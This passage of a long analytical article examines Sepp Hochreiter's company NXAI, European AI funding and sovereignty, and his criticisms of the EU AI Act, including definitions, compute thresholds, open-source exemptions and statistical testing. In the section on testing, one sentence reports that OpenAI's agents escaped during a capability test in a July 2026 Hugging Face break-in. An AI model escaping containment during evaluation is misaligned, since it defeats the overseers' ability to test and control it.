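It also covers only the code, models and other material that NXAI releases under it. Competitors can read the published papers and write their own version, unless a patent stops them. Hochreiter told Ertl in August 2026 that Google was building a team of 50 people to copy and improve on what NXAI does. He didn't say how he knew this, and Google has not confirmed it.

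### Money, graduates and an old dispute

Hochreiter was already at odds with Austrian politicians before he founded NXAI. In July 2022 Brandstätter (2022), an MP for the liberal party Neos, told parliament about a newspaper interview headlined "Es ist zum Weinen" ("It's enough to make you cry"), in which Hochreiter complained that plans for a new digital university in Linz left out computer science and AI. Brandstätter said the premiers of two German states, the chancellery in Berlin and the Hasso Plattner foundation had all urged Hochreiter to return to Germany, while Austria's science minister had not even called him.

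Weidinger (2022), from the governing People's Party, replied that Hochreiter had a secure place in Austrian research and had applied to the country's excellence programme. That application probably became Bilateral AI, which Austria later funded as a cluster of excellence. Neither speaker named a sum that the government had denied him. They argued about the new university and how much attention politicians paid to a leading researcher.

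In the August 2026 interview, Ertl recalled that Hochreiter had once asked for 60 to 100 million euros for staff and computing at his institute but had not received it. Hochreiter did not dispute the figure. He said this had led to NXAI, which immediately put 20 million into computing. NXAI was by then seeking 50 million from investors, so its earlier attempt to raise 100 million had probably fallen short.

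Americans tell Hochreiter that 50 million is far too little and that he should start with 500 million. He said he could find investors in the United States, but then the company would end up there. He blames a mindset in which Austrians prefer savings accounts and local pension funds put money into American venture capital funds instead of European companies. "Das ist verrückt" ("That's crazy"), he said. He gave no figures for the pension funds, so it's hard to tell how much money companies like his would get if the funds invested in Europe instead.

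Hochreiter points to the AI degree programme in Linz, where 3,000 students learn the techniques that Google and OpenAI use. Many leave for Meta or Google after graduating. Pay is one reason, but many graduates who came from abroad would like to stay and don't speak German well enough for local firms. More venture capital would not solve this language problem, but an Upper Austrian company willing to work in English might.

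His own employees have also left for Meta, Amazon and Google. He moves some university researchers into NXAI, where they can get higher pay and more computing power. He says the institute still lacks both.

The Japan Times wrote in March 2025 that Hochreiter's approach needs far less money and computing power than OpenAI's. This is compatible with his requests for money, because an efficient design does not make researchers cheaper to employ. Efficiency can help a small company start competing, but it doesn't keep the company ahead, since a rich competitor who copies the design gets the same savings on a much larger budget.

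### The sale of Emmi AI

Hochreiter's example of success is Emmi AI, whose models simulate physical processes such as airflow and heat for engineers. The JKU professor Johannes Brandstetter and two partners founded it in December 2024 as a spin-off from the university and NXAI, according to Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026). Hochreiter says its entire team had come from NXAI. In May 2026 the French company Mistral AI, Europe's leading developer of language models, agreed to buy Emmi AI. Emmi AI (2026) said its more than 30 researchers and engineers would join Mistral, which would have an official office in Linz.

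Ertl put the price at 900 million euros in a question to Hochreiter, who answered only that most of it was in shares. Neither company has disclosed the price, but 900 million looks too high. Invest in Austria cites insiders who speak of hundreds of millions, and French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* quotes sources who put the value close to 300 million in cash and shares. Mistral's rising value can't explain the difference. Investors valued the company at about 12 billion euros in May and 21 billion in September, so even 300 million paid entirely in shares would have grown to only about 525 million.

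The buyer was European and promised to hire more people in Linz, so the sale fits poorly with the complaint that Americans buy up Europe's companies and staff. NXAI lost the team behind its simulation work, which in 2024 it had called a central pillar of the company. In return, according to Hochreiter, it now owns shares in Mistral.

He also says that Emmi had trouble finding money. It had raised 15 million euros in April 2025, the largest first funding round for any Austrian start-up. That 15 million euros was enough to set a national record supports his point about Austrian capital.

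### What the June 2026 export controls revealed

AI sovereignty is the ability of a country or region to build and run the AI it depends on without foreign permission. Hochreiter defends it mainly on grounds of culture and ownership, but the strongest argument for it comes from US export controls. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A European company that relied on either model lost access to it for nearly three weeks and had no say in the decision.

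Eight days after the models came back, Gerstl (2026), a People's Party member of the Austrian parliament, asked what would happen if Europeans could no longer use such technology. He proposed more research in Europe and Austria. That would help in the long run, but a company can protect itself sooner by running a downloadable model on its own computers, where no foreign government can switch it off.

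Mistral sells this kind of independence. In October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). So Hochreiter was wrong to say that the large models are all American or Chinese. But downloadable models from China offer the same protection against a cut-off, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the best available. Europe still needs its own models so that it can choose the training texts and does not have to rely on foreign developers to keep giving away new versions.

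Mistral's finances also weaken his claim that Europe has no money for AI. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that the company raised 3 billion euros in September 2026. The EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the lead investors, alongside South Korea's Samsung and the American firm PSG Equity. Mistral has not moved to the United States despite taking American money. Still, investors may be more willing to back Europe's best-known AI company than a small one in Linz.

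Even Mistral is much smaller than its rivals. Anthropic was worth nearly 40 times as much in September. When it went public in November, it ended its first day of trading worth about 1.75 trillion dollars, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was more than 70 times Mistral's September valuation. European AI also depends on American hardware. NXAI trained xLSTM 7B on Nvidia processors, and the US government can restrict exports of chips as well as models.

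Several public projects address the cultural problem more directly than NXAI does:

- Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, includes Swiss German and Romansh. Its makers published the training data and code as well as the model, so anyone can check what went into it.
- EuroLLM, which the EU funds, aims to cover all the EU's official languages. ÖAW-ITA calls its first small models promising.
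- Teuken, a model with 7 billion parameters from the OpenGPT-X project, received its final tuning in all 24 EU languages, according to NVIDIA's *teuken-7b-instruct-commercial-v0.4*.
- OpenEuroLLM, a separate European consortium, and Soofi, a German project, are also working on open models with public money.

ÖAW-ITA suggests that Austria consider working with Apertus or EuroLLM so that Austrian texts enter their training data. This would do more to address the loss Hochreiter fears than another forecasting model would, and it would probably cost far less than a national language model.

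### Is industry Europe's opening?

NXAI's current strategy depends on Ortig's belief that the big AI companies would leave industry alone, but they haven't. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported a trial in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. This was only a proof of concept, and one failure in 25 attempts is a lot for a factory. Still, Mercedes-Benz, the sort of European manufacturer NXAI hopes to serve, was testing Google's technology.

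Competition also comes from within Europe. In *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026), Mistral AI says it wants to be the leading AI partner for industrial companies. It now employs the former NXAI researchers who know that market.

NXAI's best chance is probably still in small models that run inside a machine, which also let a factory keep its data on site. Hochreiter said in December 2024 that he saw great potential for xLSTM in robotics. But Google can build small models too, and has already started if Hochreiter is right about Google's team of 50.

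## His objections to the EU AI Act

In August 2026 Hochreiter told Judex that AI needs laws and standards just as cars do, but only once people are familiar with it. When Judex asked for the one recommendation he would give politicians, he said they should reduce people's fear of the technology, because frightened people don't learn how to handle it.

This makes sense for someone learning to use a chatbot at work, but less for people affected by someone else's use of AI. Knowing chatbots well is little help to a job applicant whom a program has already rejected. Many of the strictest rules in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, are meant to protect people in that position. The Act bans a few practices and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring borrowers. Most other systems face few duties or none. A separate chapter covers general-purpose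 AI models, which can do many tasks and include large language models.

Hochreiter told Judex that he had been involved with the Act from its early days and had exchanged many emails with members of the European Parliament. He said they had "keine Ahnung" ("no idea") what AI was or what it could do, and that much of what he found inadequate then is still in the text. Nobody can check this without the emails, but there is some evidence that Parliament took its vocabulary from outsiders. In Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, Christoph Schuhmann, a co-founder of the German open-source AI association LAION, traces the split between general-purpose and narrower AI to the physicist Max Tegmark, who spoke at a parliamentary hearing in March 2022 and is far more worried about AI than Hochreiter is.

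Two of Hochreiter's objections come from the Judex interview. Others are known only second-hand, from slides for a lecture that Nikolaus Forgó, a law professor at the University of Vienna, gave on 22 May 2024. In the slides, *KI* (2024), Forgó lists three "Hochreiter points" and answers them, without citing a source or saying where or when Hochreiter made them. Eight days before the lecture, Hochreiter had discussed the Act on a panel with Othmar Karas, then First Vice-President of the European Parliament (4GAMECHANGERS, *Man or machine*, 2024), and Forgó may have been responding to that.

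### Is a sine function AI?

According to Forgó's slides, Hochreiter said the definition of AI had gone "völlig daneben" (completely wrong). He explained to Judex that the law treats AI as anything that turns an input into an output through complex calculations, which the sine function also does.

His paraphrase leaves out the most important part of the definition, inference. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A pocket calculator doesn't infer how to compute a sine, because it follows a formula that a programmer gave it. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

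A small neural network trained on a thousand points of the sine curve, however, could fall under the definition because it learned its rule from examples. Within its training range, it returns almost the same numbers as the calculator. A regulator still has a reason to treat the two differently, even if that may look absurd to a mathematician. The network may be badly wrong on inputs outside its training range, where the formula is still right.

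The exact boundary between AI and other software is harder to defend. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that exclude basic data processing and simple prediction methods from the Act's definition of AI. The Commission also excluded some uses of linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, while conceding that these can infer. Logistic regression is the same calculation as a single artificial neuron, so there is no clear mathematical point at which statistics becomes AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the definition differently.

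Others share Hochreiter's objection to the Act's definition of AI. The German AI association KI Bundesverband listed the definition among its criticisms in *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024), as did the legal scholar Philipp Hacker in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). Even Forgó, who disagrees with Hochreiter elsewhere, paraphrases the definition as "something that does something", adding that it must not be rule-based. But Hochreiter conceded to Judex that AI is very hard to define. A loose definition also does limited damage, because the Act imposes hardly any duties on a warehouse forecast that counts as AI unless someone puts it to a risky use.

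### The 10²³ threshold

Hochreiter's other complaint to Judex was about general-purpose AI. He said the lawmakers had defined it as something trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

That number is not in the Act. Article 3(63) describes a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers could not easily tell whether their models fit this description, so in July 2025 the Commission added a rule of thumb in separate guidelines. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count even if its training exceeded the threshold, because it performs only one narrow task.

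The threshold in the Act itself is 10²⁵, a hundred times higher. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Forgó's slides call this threshold a "Lex Anti-OpenAI".

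Hochreiter's own language model shows how the lower line works. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works backwards through the error. For xLSTM 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens, this gives:

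6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²² FLOPs

The estimate is about 3% below the threshold. Training on another 100 billion tokens would have raised it to 1.01 × 10²³, just above the threshold. The formula also rounds the number of parameters and leaves out some of the computation in the memory cells, so a full count could be above or below the threshold. The model would probably not become more general or more dangerous in the last 3% of its training.

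Any numerical limit, including a speed limit, has this problem. The alternative is a verbal definition, and Hochreiter had already objected to one in 2023, when he supported LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, which called the term "general purpose AI" vague and said it lacked broad scientific support. The letter listed computing resources among the factors that determine a model's capabilities and risks. A FLOP count is a crude version of that idea, but a developer can calculate it before training begins.

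The Act's FLOP threshold may even favour his designs. His group found that xLSTM predicts text better than an older transformer trained with the same number of FLOPs, so an xLSTM developer can build a somewhat better model before reaching the threshold. More generally, a fixed threshold catches fewer of the capable models as training becomes more efficient. That is a good argument against relying on FLOPs alone, but acting on it would make the rules stricter.

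### Open-source models

Forgó's second-hand list includes the complaint that the Act treats foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) as a "risk" even if they are open source. This fairly describes an earlier draft, which Parliament voted for in June 2023. That draft would have required developers of foundation models, including open-source models, to assess and mitigate risks and register the models in an EU database.

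LAION had sent its letter to about nine members of Parliament on 28 April 2023, before that vote. The letter lists Hochreiter and his former supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, among its supporters, as does Hahn. LAION accepted regulation in principle but argued that heavy duties would drive small developers out and leave Europe dependent on a few foreign companies. It said that outside researchers could find faults in open models more easily, and that companies could adapt them without handing over private data. It also asked for public supercomputers. Schuhmann told Hahn that a machine with 25,000 processors, roughly what OpenAI was thought to have used for GPT-4, would cost about 2 billion euros.

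Lawmakers met much of the letter's main request, so its complaint no longer applies to most open models. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under a ban or must meet transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Under Article 53(2), developers of open-source general-purpose models do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model, but they must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

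The exemption probably would not help NXAI, however. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines limit it to licences without major restrictions on use, and NXAI's licence requires large companies to get separate permission before using xLSTM 7B commercially. If the model counts as general-purpose, NXAI would probably have to meet all four duties. There is also some tension between the letter and Hochreiter's conduct that year, since he supported a plea for open research while keeping the idea for xLSTM secret.

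A second, undated letter, LAION's *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, went further and asked lawmakers to regulate how people use AI rather than the algorithms. It lists Hochreiter as a board member of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Regulating use creates a problem when a company builds a CV sorter on someone else's model, because the company is responsible for the use but may know little about the model. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on interviews, found that stakeholders viewed the Act broadly positively, but that companies working on high-risk systems had trouble getting compliance information, particularly with open-source models. Freeing open-source developers from paperwork can therefore create more paperwork for other European companies.

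### Does the Act protect OpenAI?

The most serious charge on Forgó's list is that the Act stops Hochreiter's model from competing with OpenAI. According to this charge, OpenAI's models were already on the market, but from 2025 Hochreiter would no longer be allowed to launch his own.

The Act contains no such ban. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who launches a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to meet the duties from the first day. Mistral released its Large 4 model more than a year later, so a European company can still enter the market.

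Older models do have an advantage, though. Under Article 111(3), models launched before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A newcomer in September 2025 therefore had to do paperwork at once that an established competitor could put off for almost two years. But the extra time applies to individual models rather than companies, so OpenAI gets none for the models it has launched since the cutoff, and xLSTM 7B, published in December 2024, qualifies just as OpenAI's models from that year do.

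The cost of the duties matters more than the head start. According to an article on Verfassungsblog (2023), compliance would make up roughly 1% of total development costs for models smaller than GPT-4, which Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha could afford. A speaker at a Science Media Center (2024) briefing agreed that start-ups building advanced foundation models could usually bear the cost, because such models are already so expensive to develop, but was more worried about small and medium-sized firms.

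These estimates fit a company like Mistral better than one that follows Hochreiter's philosophy. Documentation costs don't fall much when a model is small and efficient, so they take up a larger share of a small budget. However, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to NXAI's forecasting model TiRex, because it doesn't generate text and was trained with far less than 10²³ FLOPs.

### Forgó's reply: copyright and data protection

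Forgó argues that Hochreiter's competition charge targets the wrong law. He writes in his slides that the problem "is not about the AI Act at all" (translated) but about intellectual property and data protection.

His example is Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the company had trained it on publicly available or licensed data, but when asked whether this included YouTube videos, she said she was not sure. A European newcomer would be unwise to give the same answer, and Forgó says that whoever starts later has to run faster than the leader.

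Austrian copyright law, which follows an EU directive, has two rules for copying works to analyse them by computer. A research institution may copy works to which it has lawful access for scientific research. Others may copy works only if the rights holder has not forbidden it, for instance in a machine-readable notice on a website. Forgó quotes a notice from the legal publisher LexisNexis that forbids customers to feed its content to large language models. In Linz, the university can rely on the research rule, but NXAI, as a company, generally has to respect such refusals.

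In a 2023 interview with Analytics India Magazine, Hochreiter said that developers are not allowed to use certain books for training, that OpenAI had been naive to use all the data, and that lawsuits might follow. Copyright also affects his cultural argument, because a model meant to know modern European literature needs books whose authors and publishers can refuse permission.

Forgó is right that the Act is not the main obstacle, but he separates the two subjects too sharply. Article 53(1)(c) requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including those refusals. According to recital 106, this applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from laxer rules abroad. Recitals are not binding, and courts may disagree about how far the duty reaches. If they follow the recital, the Act will reduce the advantage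 that Hochreiter says it gives to American companies. The Act does not change EU data protection law, so a newcomer still needs a legal basis for training on texts that contain personal data.

### Documents instead of tests

Hochreiter's best criticism of the Act is in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), which argued that the draft required a huge volume of documents but set no testable standard of quality. A company could thus document everything correctly and still sell a system that often fails.

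They want every assessment to start with a precise description of where people will use the system, so that testers can draw random cases from that setting. A risk analysis then sets the acceptable failure rate. Finally, testers draw cases that had no influence on training and count the failures. The result holds only for the setting described. In the paper's example, a knife that works in private kitchens in Europe may fail at a different rate in commercial kitchens or in China.

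Companies might prefer paperwork to testing because testing requires so many cases. If a system handles 299 random cases without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they need 2,995 cases without a failure. For a medical system, each case might be a patient whose diagnosis a doctor has to confirm. According to the paper, this effort is often unavoidable.

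The paper also rejects the idea that "representative" training data makes a system fair. Training does not give every example equal influence, so only a test of the finished model can show whether it treats groups differently. The paper argues that developers should be free to choose their training data as long as the model passes such a test.

The final Act partly does this. Article 9(8) requires developers to test high-risk systems before launch against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. It does not fix the thresholds or require random samples from the place of use. The Act leaves much of that detail to technical standards, most of which are still unfinished.

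The method works best for systems with one well-defined job. Nessler and colleagues admit that testing a chatbot with random questions reveals little about how it responds to a user who is deliberately looking for a forbidden answer. AI agents pose a similar problem because they can search for unexpected routes themselves. Nessler and colleagues linked catastrophic scenarios only to "self-optimizing" AI, which they said nobody was seriously considering releasing. That position is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their abilities.

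The three warned that legal limits on what chatbots may discuss as personal assistants would censor ideas before people had formed them. They added that if everyone wrote political texts with such assistants, it might become difficult to argue for lifting the limits. A few months earlier, Hochreiter had told Analytics India Magazine that the first thing needed was some rules about what a language model can say. The two positions are compatible if he meant rules set by developers. The Act contains no general list of forbidden topics for chatbots.

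The paper also argued that compulsory watermarks were unlikely to stop fake news, because malicious users can remove them. It proposed that cameras and websites cryptographically sign genuine material instead. Lawmakers nevertheless required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. These marks can still help identify content from ordinary users who have no reason to remove them, and Europe can use both methods.

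Hochreiter's co-author Thomas Doms worked for TÜV Austria, which earns money from certification, so the call for compulsory testing was also in the company's commercial interest. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper Hochreiter co-wrote, presents an audit catalogue that translates the Act's duties into specific criteria. The Linz institute and TÜV Austria have been developing the catalogue since 2019. The auditors report that developers let test data leak into training, or describe a system's intended setting too loosely. These findings are hard to reconcile with Hochreiter's advice to hold off on rules until people know the technology, because by then companies would have been selling systems with these faults for years.

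### The duties in force in December 2026

The missing standards have delayed the part of the Act this criticism applies to. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The EU has meanwhile amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk rules partly because the standards are late.

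| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for newly launched general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material; marking duties for certain content generators launched before August 2026 |
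| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models launched before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

So in December 2026 the bans and the duties for new general-purpose models apply, but a company selling software that ranks job applicants has another year before it must follow the high-risk rules. The last date may matter most to NXAI because it wants to put its models into machines and robots, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of a regulated product can count as high-risk.

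In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, whereas Hochreiter and his co-authors had objected that it requires the wrong things. A later deadline does not address their objection unless the standards bodies use the time to specify valid tests.
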